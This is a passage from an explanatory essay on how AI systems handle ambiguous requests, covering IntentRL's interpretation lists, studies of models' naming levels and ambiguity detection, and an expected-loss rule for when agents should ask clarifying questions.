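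PiClick beat the best earlier methods on seven of nine benchmarks and performed about as well on the other two. Yan and colleagues also report that its selections agree well with people's own. A correct selection saves the user from looking through the candidates. But the component uses only the image and the clicks, with no information about why the user wants the mask, so a program that shows only its selection still guesses the user's intent without telling them.

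### Readings with labels

A text answer has no outlines, so it has to put the levels into words. When the readings are nested, a few words can be enough. "The ear of a Dalmatian" names both the part and the breed, and most people can infer that the animal is a dog.

Other questions need a separate answer for each level. The answer to "How many headers does this site have?" could be 1 if the user means the shared template, or 40 if they mean the headers on individual pages. Answering "1 or 40" would be useless without labels showing what each number counts.

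*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* presents IntentRL, a method for training a language model to write such labelled lists. The model first reasons about what the request could mean, then writes up to five interpretations, each with an answer. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write interpretations for the training data, which needs only the right answers to each question. Researchers can collect these when several people answer the same question differently.

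To score an output, the program pairs the model's answers with the right ones so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Each answer can belong to only one pair. For database queries, similarity is 1 if two queries return the same data and 0 otherwise. For ordinary questions, it depends on how many words the answers share. The program then uses one of two rewards:

recall reward = total similarity of the pairs / number of right answers

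precision reward = total similarity of the pairs / number of answers the model gave

The recall reward is used for questions with several right answers, and the precision reward for questions with only one. Suppose a user points at the Dalmatian's ear and asks "What is this?", and the right answers are "an ear", "a dog" and "a Dalmatian". Another user asks "What breed is this?", and only "a Dalmatian" is right. If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the rewards are as follows.

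| The model's answers | Reward for "What is this?" (recall) | Reward for "What breed is this?" (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| "A Dalmatian" | 0.33 | 1 |
| "A dog", "a Dalmatian" | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| "An ear", "a dog", "a Dalmatian" | 1 | 0.33 |
| The same three, plus "a cat" and "a collar" | 1 | 0.2 |

The last row shows a weakness of the recall reward. When the question is ambiguous, the reward does not penalize the two wrong answers, so only the clear questions train the model to keep its lists short.

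The model doesn't know which reward will apply, so it has to estimate how likely it is that the level is open. Call this probability *q*, and suppose the model is choosing between all three answers and "a Dalmatian" alone. The expected rewards are

three answers: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/3

one answer: q × 1/3 + (1 − q) × 1

These are equal when *q* is 1/2, so a model that maximises its reward will list all three whenever it estimates that the level is more likely to be open than not.

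The mix of training questions therefore matters. Only 741 of the 6,468 training questions about conversations (11 percent) were ambiguous, so the researchers repeated these until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, the share of ambiguous test questions for which the model found every right answer fell from 61.0 to 15.5 percent. For database queries, it fell from 74.1 to 9.2 percent. How often a model lists alternatives is therefore partly a design choice, and a mix that works well in training may produce too many lists for users whose requests are mostly clear.

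### Results on conversations and databases

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, separately for two tasks: answering questions about a passage after a short conversation, and turning requests into database queries. They compared it with models that were instructed to list interpretations but had no special training. The table covers only the ambiguous test questions.

| Task and model | Right answers found | Listed answers that were right | Questions with every right answer found |
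|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, Qwen3 4B with instructions | 62.3% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Conversations, Qwen3 235B (reasoning) with instructions | 66.2% | 49.7% | 50.4% |
| Conversations, IntentRL | 78.1% | 53.5% | 61.0% |
| Databases, Qwen3 4B with instructions | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 with instructions | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| Databases, IntentRL | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% |

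The small trained model, IntentRL, found more of the right answers than much larger models. Part of this advantage came from training on the same kinds of ambiguity as the test. On a set of databases it had not trained on, IntentRL found every right answer for 49.1 percent of the questions. The 235B model without reasoning, given only instructions, did so for 38.2 percent, though a larger share of the answers it listed were right. The training seems to carry over to new databases, but with a smaller lead.

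IntentRL often listed too many answers when a question was clear. In the conversation task, it found the right answer to 90.9 percent of clear questions, but only 40.7 percent of the answers it listed were right. In the database task, the figures were 88.7 and 74.7 percent. The database task gives the model a more exact signal, since a program can check whether two queries return the same data.

Asking an ordinary model the same question many times doesn't produce a good list of readings. Ten separate responses from the untrained small model to each ambiguous database request never covered all the right answers, because the model kept giving the same reading. A model that writes its readings one after another can take the earlier ones into account and give a different one.

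Three people judged whether each of 172 interpretations fitted its answer, and on average they found that about nine in ten did. Stating the interpretation is useful even when the answer is wrong, because the user can see which reading the answer assumes and reject it.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* also compares lists with clarifying questions. In the best version of the comparison, IntentRL asked an open question, a larger model tried to write every reply a user might give, and IntentRL answered each one. This recovered every right answer for 55.3 percent of the ambiguous conversation questions, compared with 61.0 percent for a list. For databases, the figures were 63.4 and 74.1 percent. Some of the clarifying questions addressed the wrong uncertainty, and the simulated users missed some possible replies. But IntentRL had no training in asking questions, and a real user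 needs an answer only for the reading they intended, so the comparison probably understates what asking can achieve.

Few of these questions tested levels of abstraction. The conversation data includes some that do, such as whether pupils were reading "novels" or one particular book, but most of its ambiguous questions are about what a word like "he" refers to. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can be trained to list several readings than that it will list the right levels of abstraction.

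### Lists that are too long or too short

If an assistant gives five readings of 60 words each, the user has to read 300 words to find the 60 they wanted. Some of the readings may also be duplicates. In one example from the paper, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, but four of the model's five interpretations were rewordings of the same reading. A system can remove such duplicates by running the queries and comparing the results.

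Long lists also weaken the argument from recognition. People can compare three outlines at a glance, but comparing three paragraphs or three database queries takes longer, and may take more time than answering a clarifying question. Someone using a screen reader hears the options one by one, so one sentence that combines the levels may work better, such as "This is the ear of a Dalmatian, a breed of dog."

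A short list can leave out the right level. A set of three masks that shows a person, a shirt and a sleeve leaves out a cuff button and all the shirts in the picture. IntentRL stops at five readings, which is enough for most questions in its test data. But about 7 percent of the questions in AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, have more than five readings, and one has 41.

Readings can also multiply when a request leaves two things open. "Remove the header" could mean one line of text or the whole block, and it could apply to this page, this section of the site or every page, which makes six readings. For requests with many readings, the paper suggests that a clarifying question may work better.

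As with the options in a clarifying question, the paper recommends also letting users reply in their own words. It leaves open which format users prefer and reports no study of this. The claim that people recognise the right level faster than they can specify it is therefore plausible but untested for text.

### Why a list fails for actions

A system can show several answers, but it often can't carry out several readings of an instruction. Take the film database again. If the user asks to see "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the system can show two lists, and the user can ignore the wrong one. Now suppose the user asks to delete those films. There are two readings:

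- The budget applies to both genres, so the system deletes the horror films and thrillers that cost 20 million.
- The budget applies only to thrillers, so the system deletes every horror film, along with the thrillers that cost 20 million.

Every film in the first group is also in the second, so carrying out both readings has the same result as carrying out the second alone. A user who meant the first loses all the other horror films. Similarly, removing the line of text, then the block, then the headers on every page leaves the site with no headers. When each broader reading of a deletion request includes the narrower ones, carrying out all of them amounts to carrying out the broadest, which is a too-broad error for everyone who meant something narrower.

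The list therefore has to come before the action, which makes it a multiple-choice question. The paper proposes using its interpretations this way, with the user selecting the one they meant. This can be more helpful than an ordinary question because each option can be shown with its result. For example, a coding agent could make each edit in a separate copy of the project and show the resulting pages side by side.

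Previews are easier in image editors because an outline already serves as one. Selecting the person instead of the shirt changes nothing until the user applies an effect. A coding agent has to do more work, since it must prepare and check several edits and will throw most of them away. The user also has to be present to choose.

Some actions have effects that can't be confined to a separate copy. If a user asks an assistant to email "the team" about a delay, the assistant can show who would receive the email if "the team" meant the project group, the department or the whole company. But it can't send all three emails and let the user choose one afterwards.

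## Do current models share people's default level and notice when the level is open?

A system that commits to one reading relies on its default level matching the user's, while one that asks or gives several readings has to notice that the level is open. Researchers have tested language models on both abilities, but mostly with picture naming and general-knowledge questions, and mostly on models that newer ones have since surpassed.

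### What models call a picture

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested whether models name pictures at the basic level, as people do. The researchers used two small open models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D. The pictures came from Ecoset, which has about 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, such as "airplane", "anchor" and "antelope". The researchers randomly chose 50 images per category, or 28,250 in total, and told each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted a reply as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

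Llama used the basic-level name in 60 percent of its replies and Molmo in 52 percent. Sawyer and colleagues had set the threshold at 50 percent, reasoning that people use this name most, so they concluded that both models share the human preference.

The scoring makes this hard to judge. "A Dalmatian dog" would count as basic-level because it contains the word "dog", even though it names the breed, while "a puppy" would not count. Replies that don't count could be narrower names, broader names, synonyms or mistakes, but the paper treats them all as subordinate or superordinate. The rates therefore don't show whether a model that departs from the basic level tends to be too specific or too general. The students in the 1976 naming study nearly always used the basic name, but they saw different pictures, and nobody asked people to name the Ecoset ones.

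Without the instruction to use few words, the models often wrote long descriptions in which Sawyer and colleagues could find no clear preference for one level. One such description called the same object "an Air Canada passenger plane" and then "the plane". Assistants often answer at this length, so a user may get a reply that mixes several levels without the assistant having chosen among them.

Other work shows that models can be too general. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers "I see a conifer" when the picture shows a Norway spruce. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) separates errors that are "correct but generic" from those that are "wrong but specific", and finds that a tailored prompt can address the generic ones. This suggests that in some of these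 cases the model could already identify the object. The general name may then reflect the model's default level, which a developer could change without a better model or image.

### Telling a model to be an expert

An obvious way to adjust the default for a birdwatcher is to tell the model to act as a bird expert. Sawyer and colleagues tried a version of this on the same images. They told each model to name the kind of expert who deals with the object, say that it was one, and then describe the object in minimal words. For an image of an anchor, one model generated the expert title "Marinier" and the description "a black anchor with a yellow rope".

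| Replies containing the basic-level name | Llama, plain prompt | Llama, expert prompt | Molmo, plain prompt | Molmo, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 60% | 54% | 52% | 49% |
| Living things | 64% | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| Other things | 58% | 51% | 51% | 49% |

In the first version of the paper, the researchers interpreted the drop as the shift psychologists had found in human experts. But the drop was only 3 to 6 points, far less than the difference Tanaka and Taylor found between experts' naming inside and outside their own field. The drop was also larger for objects in Llama but for living things in Molmo. Some of the drop may be unrelated to levels, because the researchers cut off every reply at 30 tokens (short pieces of text). The opening declaration used up some of these, so some replies may have ended before the name appeared.

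Sawyer and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Expert Prompting Doesn't Grant Expertise*. In a thesis version, which kept the original title, *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025), the models again used fewer basic-level names when prompted as experts, but they did not become more accurate. People who use narrower names in their own field usually know more about it, but a model that uses them because of a prompt may only have changed its vocabulary. It will then tend to be wrong more often, because a narrower name, such as "song thrush" instead of "thrush", is a riskier guess.

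In an earlier study, the effect also depended on the model. *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* (Leong and Lake, 2024) used a system prompt, a preamble that sets how a model should respond, to tell two models to act as experts. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time, then used narrower names in the expert's field, but the open model LLaVA did not.

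The expert persona also made GPT-4V less specific outside the expert's field. When told to be a bird expert, it called dogs "dog" more often than with no persona, so it must have used some breed names by default. Leong and Lake conclude that it normally behaves like someone with moderate expertise. A prompt that a developer writes for one purpose can therefore change how specific the model is on other subjects. For example, an app that tells its model to be an ornithologist may become less likely to mention that a dog in a photograph is a Dalmatian.

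Prompting a model to talk like an expert matches the user's level only if the user is also an expert. A vet talking to a child says "dog", even though the vet knows the breed. Telling the model who the user is may therefore work better than giving it an expert persona, but neither study tested this.

### The kinds people can name

Offering a narrower reading of a request requires knowing which narrower kinds people recognise. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and hammers. They kept the 1,696 types that at least one in ten participants had listed.

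Dogs and pasta each had 31 such types, while sunflowers and rubber plants each had one. These counts roughly indicate which requests are likely to leave the level open. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog could have any of several well-known breeds in mind, but few people who ask for a sunflower are thinking of a particular variety.

Pedrotti and colleagues then gave the same task to eight models, six that handle only text and two that also handle images. They checked whether each type a model gave appeared at least once in a very large collection of Italian web pages. The share that did ranged from 53 percent for Mistral 7B to 82 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Across all eight models, 85 percent of the types of food appeared, but only 52 percent of the types of plant.

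Many of the failures were plausible inventions. Llama gave the real names "red fir" and "Douglas fir", then added "white Scotch fir" and "red California fir", which do not exist. A real but rare name could also fail the check, so the true rate of invention may be somewhat lower. Still, a clarifying question that offers a non-existent kind of fir would confuse the user, and a list of readings would be worse, because it would also give an answer about that fir.

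The study also compared how people and models organise these kinds, including which ones they consider typical, and found low agreement. A system that offers the first few kinds it generates may therefore leave out the ones its users would think of first. The models were fairly small and worked in Italian, so larger current models may well do better.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

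Asking and listing both depend on the system noticing that there is something to ask about. Su and Cardie tested whether models notice, and whether they act on it. They took 1,000 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They gave these to ten models, six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, in two ways:

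1. The model simply received the question. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then labelled whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.
2. In a separate run, the model had to judge whether the question was ambiguous and explain why.

The table shows six of the ten models. The third column of figures is the average of the first two. Tossing a coin would score 50 percent on that average.

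| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Average | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 62% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 55% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
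| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

(The paper's text calls the Claude models 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, but one of its appendix tables lists Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the versions are uncertain.)

Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognized most of the ambiguous ones. When simply given those questions, they hardly ever asked for clarification, and between 80 and 95 percent of replies only answered the question. The real share of answer-only replies may be even higher. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5 percent of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification 0.3 percent of the time, yet the labelling model put only 91.7 percent of its replies in the "only answered" group.

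There is a clear gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it, but saying that GPT-4o "knows" which questions are ambiguous overstates its ability. It identified 80 percent of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most questions ambiguous, including 62 percent of the clear ones. It also called 65 percent of the rewritten questions ambiguous, though annotators had written each of them to have a single meaning. If 20 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, a system that used GPT-4o's judgment to decide when to ask would flag 16 of them, but also about 50 of the 80 clear ones.

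In some of these false alarms, the model may have spotted a reading that the annotators missed, since *What Is a Clarification?* reports that AmbigQA's annotations are often incomplete. But the models' behaviour suggests that they were not tracking ambiguity closely. Claude Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous.

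Su and Cardie suspect that training causes the gap, because human raters tend to reward replies that answer the question. If so, methods that train models to ask could narrow it. But these methods would not fix the models' weak judgment, and a model that learns to act on weak judgment will ask many needless questions.

### Levels are what models overlook

Su and Cardie also used GPT-5 to sort the models' explanations into seven types. One type, scope, covers questions that leave the level open, such as one about a war that could mean the whole war or a single battle. Another, identity, covers unrelated things that share a name, such as the several Ben Stones.

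People often explained an ambiguity by saying that the question did not specify its scope. Almost all the models cited scope far less often than people did, and identity more often. So even a model that spots ambiguity fairly well in general may do worse on ambiguity about scope, which is the kind that matters here.

Two failures could produce this result. A model may have overlooked most of the scope questions, in which case it would rarely cite scope, because the analysis covers only the questions that each model correctly called ambiguous. Or it may have recognized that those questions were ambiguous but explained the ambiguity differently, for example by treating the Western Front and a single battle as two separate things the question might mean. The first failure is more serious, because a model that overlooks an open level will never ask about it, while a model that explains the ambiguity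 differently could still ask a useful question.

The wording of the test may partly explain why the models missed ambiguity about scope. The instructions told them that an ambiguous question might refer to different "entities, time periods, or contexts", but did not mention levels of detail. A model following this list would naturally look for people who share a name. An easy way to test this explanation would be to ask models directly whether the request could apply to a part, a whole or a wider group, and see whether they still miss the ambiguity.

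### How retrieved pages discourage questions

Many assistants search for relevant pages before they answer. Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages added to each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones. But they also made clarifying questions even rarer. On ambiguous questions, the rate fell for eight of the ten models and rose for none. Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent, and Claude Haiku's from 4.9 to 2.4 percent.

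The passages had a less consistent effect on judgments of ambiguity. With them, GPT-4o correctly identified 62 percent of the ambiguous questions, down from 80, and 64 percent of the clear ones, up from 38. Six models identified fewer ambiguous questions with the passages, and four identified more. Su and Cardie think the passages mainly act as a sign that the question has an answer. For example, if a model is asked where fighting happened in the First World War and given a page about the Western Front, the page supplies an answer but no indication that the user might have wanted a particular battle.

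This is consistent with using context to infer the level. Earlier requests, an open file or a set of examples can be evidence of what the user meant. An encyclopedia page contains facts about the subject, not the user, so it should seldom make one intended level more likely than another. If anything, it should reveal more readings, because it mentions places and periods that the question left out.

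A coding agent may face the same problem with the files it opens. Once it finds a header in the current file, it has something to remove, and the request looks complete. Su and Cardie's results suggest that finding a workable target could make the agent less likely to ask, just when it should check for others.

### What newer models change

The models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026. Llama 3.2 and Molmo date from 2024, and GPT-4V from 2023. Newer models can probably tell more breeds apart, which could make their default names more specific, but we can't tell from the older results how much more specific.

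On noticing, *What Is a Clarification?* tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5. In one test, each model was instructed once to list all the plausible answers to an ambiguous question. The score, out of 100, combines the share of listed answers that were right with the share of right answers that the model listed, counting only those it could give when someone specified which reading of the question was meant.

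| Model | Score on 100 carefully checked questions | Lists that were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 23 | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 41 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 35% |

Larger models were much better at producing several valid readings in one reply. GPT-5.5 scored 62 when it answered the same question 50 separate times, and it did better when it gave a single list. This supports showing several readings, though about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's lists still contained a wrong answer or left out a right one.

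Progress was less clear for instructions to a database, which are closer to requests such as "remove the header". On 96 ambiguous requests, GPT-5.5 scored 52 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 53. GPT-5.5's list was exactly right for 11 percent of the requests, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

A model may also notice the alternative readings of a question without being able to answer them. In Su and Cardie's tests, the best model answered every rewritten version correctly for only about a fifth of the ambiguous questions. *What Is a Clarification?* found that GPT-5.5, the strongest model it tested, could answer far fewer readings on average than the questions had. Even if these models had noticed every reading, a response meant to cover them all would often have been incomplete. If a system asks a clarifying question instead, it has to answer only the reading the user picks.

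Giving models an explicit rule for when to ask brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when ambiguity prevented an answer. The rule was to ask if they knew several valid answers, answer if they knew one, and decline if they knew none. CircleClar, a method that writes out the candidate answers and checks each one, usually chose better. A system may therefore need to write down the possible levels before deciding whether to ask, since an instruction to keep them in mind seems too weak.

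However, the rule treats a question as clear if the model can answer only one reading, even if it identifies others. For example, "remove the header" would count as clear for an agent that can edit the open page but not the rest of the site. The user would still want to know that the other pages have headers too.

*ClarEval* (2026) measures how well coding agents ask for clarification when instructions are ambiguous. In one of its examples, a user wants something "organized", and GPT-5 Coder immediately asks whether that means sorting a list. Weaker models either take several turns to reach the same question or make an unsafe assumption. So newer agents can ask good questions, at least when a word in the request is obviously vague. The ambiguity in a phrase like "the header" is easier to miss, because it looks like the name of one definite thing.

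## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that notices several possible levels has to decide whether to ask which one the user means. Asking interrupts the user and delays the work, and often the agent would have guessed right anyway. But a wrong guess can do far more harm than an interruption, so the decision depends on how likely each reading is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### The expected-loss rule

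Decision theory puts a number on the harm each mistake does, called its loss. The agent can't know in advance whether it will make a mistake, so it works out an average loss for each action, weighted by the probabilities of the readings:

expected loss of an action = Σ P(reading) × loss if the user meant that reading

The agent's best guess is the action with the lowest expected loss. The agent should ask a question if the loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss of that guess. Otherwise, it should act on the guess.

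The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user says "remove the header", and the agent infers from context a probability of 0.2 that the user means one line of text, 0.6 that they mean the whole block on this page, and 0.2 that they mean the headers on every page. A too-narrow error has a penalty of 1, roughly the trouble of sending a second message to finish the job. A too-broad error has a penalty of 2, because the user has to notice what is missing and get it back.

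| The agent removes | Loss if the user meant the line (0.2) | Loss if the user meant the block (0.6) | Loss if the user meant every page (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The block | 2 | 0 | 1 | **0.6** |
| The headers on every page | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

The best guess is the block, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

Now suppose the loss from a too-broad error is 10, perhaps because changes go live immediately and customers lose the menu. Removing the line still has an expected loss of 0.8, because it is the narrowest reading and can't be too broad. The expected loss rises to 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 for the block and to 8 for every page. Removing the line is now the best guess, although only one user in five meant it.

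| Cost of a too-broad error | Best guess | Its expected loss | If a question costs 0.3 | If a question costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The block | 0.6 | Ask | Remove the block |
| 10 | The line | 0.8 | Ask | Ask |

So acting on the most likely level isn't always best. An agent that does what the user probably meant, without considering how bad each kind of error would be, has left out part of the decision. In this example, the block stops being the best guess to act on once a too-broad error is more than three times as bad as a too-narrow one.

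The same figures show that a dangerous mistake is not always a reason to ask. Removing the line never costs more than 0.8 on average, so a question that costs 0.9 isn't worth asking here, however much damage a too-broad error would do. The agent can remove the line and let the user ask for more. If it couldn't remove just the line, its best guess under the higher cost for a too-broad error would be the block, and even a question costing 2 would be worth asking. Questions are therefore most valuable when the agent has no cautious option.

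A cautious agent can still annoy users. If 100 users type "remove the header" and the agent always removes one line, 80 of them have to write again. Under the rule, removing one line is still the better choice, because those 80 small losses add up to less than the loss of 220 from removing the block, which comes mostly from 20 large losses. But users may lose patience with an agent that keeps doing too little, and each later follow-up message would then be a larger loss than the first.

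### Wait, ask or act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out an early form of this rule. It describes LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar.

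Horvitz uses utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, where the header example uses losses. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, then

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the utilities are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action | The user wants the calendar | The user does not want it |
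|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

These give expected utilities of *p* for opening the calendar, 0.7 + 0.2*p* for asking and 1 − 0.6*p* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best while *p* is below 0.375, asking is best between 0.375 and 0.875, and opening the calendar is best above that. The program therefore needs only two thresholds. LookOut let users specify the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

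The thresholds depend on the situation. Opening an unwanted window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for asking. For example, if the utility of doing nothing for someone who wants the calendar falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the probability at which asking becomes worthwhile drops from 0.375 to 0.27.

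How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when it is asked. Horvitz measured how long users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored a question, it disappeared after a while, and it stayed longer when the program calculated that the user was likely to want help.

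A coding agent could make its questions less disruptive in a similar way. If the user asks it to add a contact form and remove the header, and it has a question about the header, it can leave the question on the screen and build the form first. A user who is watching can answer at once, and one who has gone to lunch loses little time. An agent that stops all work until it gets an answer may do nothing for the whole lunch break, even if the question takes two seconds to answer.

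### Which direction is safe

One of the paper's principles is that a system uncertain about its user's goal should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week, which gave the user a useful starting point and nothing to undo.

LookOut fell back to a broader level, which was safe because showing a week does no harm and the week contains the right day. For the same reason, "a dog" is a safe answer when the breed is unclear. When an agent deletes something, the narrower level is usually safer, because a broader deletion destroys more. An agent therefore can't always go broader or always go narrower when in doubt.

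Even for deletions, the narrow reading isn't always safer. Suppose a customer's home address has appeared in the header by mistake, and the user asks the agent to remove the header. Leaving the address on other pages could be much worse than removing a few headers too many. If removing too little has a loss of 10 and removing too much has a loss of 1, the expected losses are 8 for the line, 2.2 for the block and 0.8 for every page. With the same probabilities as before, the best guess is now to clear every page.

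For ordinary edits, too-broad errors probably have the higher cost, since developers in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* took over the work most often after overreach. If a single click can restore an earlier version of a file, the cost of a too-broad error might fall from 10 to 2. The best guess then changes from the line back to the block, and a question costing 0.7 is no longer worth asking.

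This fits another of the paper's principles, which is to design a system so that poor guesses do little harm. For an agent that edits files, a reliable undo could remove the need for more questions than a better model of what users mean. Undo doesn't help with a message the agent has already sent or a page customers have already seen.

### What the example assumes

The header example assumes that the agent can extend a narrow action later. This holds if the user soon notices what is missing and is still there to ask for more. If delays in noticing double the average loss from a too-narrow error to 2, removing the line has an expected loss of 1.6. Removing the line is still the best guess if a too-broad error has a loss of 10, but the maximum loss the agent should accept from asking a question doubles. Reporting exactly what it removed would reduce the loss from a too-narrow error again.

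The example also assigns the same loss to every too-narrow error. But if the user meant every page, an agent that removes a single line falls further short than one that removes the block. Applying the rule to a real project would require a separate loss for each pair of readings.

Finally, it assumes that a question always gets a correct reply. *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems* drops this assumption. Its framework for deciding when to ask considers whether the user has the knowledge the system needs, is willing to provide it and would understand the request. If the agent falls back on its best guess whenever it gets no useful reply, then

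cost of asking = cost of the question + P(no useful reply) × expected loss of the best guess

Suppose each of the three conditions holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance of a useful reply is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. When too-broad errors cost 10, asking a question that itself costs 0.7 has an expected total cost of 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.8 ≈ 0.92. The agent would lose only 0.8 by removing the line, so it should no longer ask. A question that costs 0.3 is still worth asking in both versions of the example.

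A wrong answer to a clarifying question is worse than no answer. A user who misunderstands the question and says "every page" gives the agent a reason to delete pages the user wants to keep, which the question was meant to prevent. An agent that allows for this would still show the user the list of pages before deleting anything.

### The price of a question in a business assistant

The rule needs a figure for the cost of a question. Developers seldom publish one, but their choices can imply it. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold by hand is assuming some balance of costs and benefits, whether or not they write it down.

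*ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides when Adobe's assistant for business users should ask a clarifying question. Separate components check whether the user's query is ambiguous in general, whether it could concern more than one Adobe product, and whether a name in it matches several database entries. A language model then uses the results to decide whether to ask, and writes the question. If a user types only "ABC", an ordinary model might ask "What do you mean by ABC?", while ECLAIR can ask whether the user means the dataset or the segment of that name. The user answers by clicking a button, which takes little effort.

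The researchers tested ECLAIR on 100 real queries that were still unclear after the assistant took the earlier conversation into account. People judged which queries needed a clarifying question. The researchers compared ECLAIR with GPT-3.5, which received ten worked examples and followed an existing ambiguity detector. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Out of 100 queries | Earlier method | ECLAIR |
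|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 82 | 52 |
| Questions asked needlessly | 22 | 5 |
| Necessary questions not asked | 12 | 27 |

ECLAIR asked far fewer needless questions but missed more than twice as many necessary ones. Murzaku and colleagues preferred this result because their main goal was for the product to ask only when absolutely necessary.

ECLAIR asked about 30 fewer questions but missed about 15 more necessary ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a question costs more than half of what the assistant loses, on average, by guessing when it should have asked. In the first version of the header example, where the best guess has an expected loss of 0.6, a question would have to cost more than 0.3.

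That seems high if the user can answer the question with one click and would otherwise get an answer about the wrong dataset. It is easier to justify if the user can spot a wrong answer at a glance and rephrase. The test did not measure how much trouble a question or a wrong answer causes the user. It also left out queries that an automatic detector had judged clear. Such queries are more common in everyday use, so avoiding needless questions would matter more there.

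The developers also found that some users treat the assistant like a search engine and type only keywords. For these users, inferring the intention often worked better than asking. In at least one case, where the query was only a name, the people who labelled the test queries instead wrote a question asking what the user wanted to know about it. Someone reading a query in isolation may think it needs clarifying, while the user who typed it expects results and would rather skim them than answer a question. Such labels can therefore overstate how often users want a system to ask.

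The team also tried a less demanding alternative, in which the assistant answers first and mentions the ambiguity at the end. Users who got the right answer can ignore the note with almost no effort. Like a list of several readings, though, this approach doesn't suit actions that are hard to reverse.

### Questions that save a phone call

A wrong guess was more expensive at Amazon. *ASK* (Sahay, Tekumalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that helps customers fix products they bought. A customer might write that their earphones have trouble connecting, without saying whether they are wired or wireless. If the chatbot suggests the wrong fix, the customer may contact a human agent or return the product.

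The researchers added their clarifying-question method to the chatbot and ran a four-week trial across six product categories. The share of customers who adopted the chatbot's self-help rose by 35 percent, contacts with human customer service fell by 12.7 percent, and product returns also fell. These are unusually direct measures of what questions are worth because they are based on what customers did rather than on how an annotator or simulated user judged the conversation.

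These results don't show how much the questions themselves helped, since the new method also changed which help pages the chatbot found and how it chose its questions. But if the questions had mostly annoyed people, more customers would probably have asked for a human.

The method also adjusts how broad its questions are. Like many chatbots, this one searches a collection of help pages before it replies. For a vague request, the search may return pages that all share one assumption. If every page about earphones that won't connect concerns Bluetooth, a question based on those pages will ask about Bluetooth, which is useless to someone whose earphones have a wire. The method therefore sorts requests into three groups:

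- If the request is clear, the chatbot shows the solution.
- If it is slightly ambiguous, the chatbot asks a question that separates the pages it has found.
- If it is very vague, the chatbot asks about a general feature of the product, such as wired or wireless, from a list prepared in advance.

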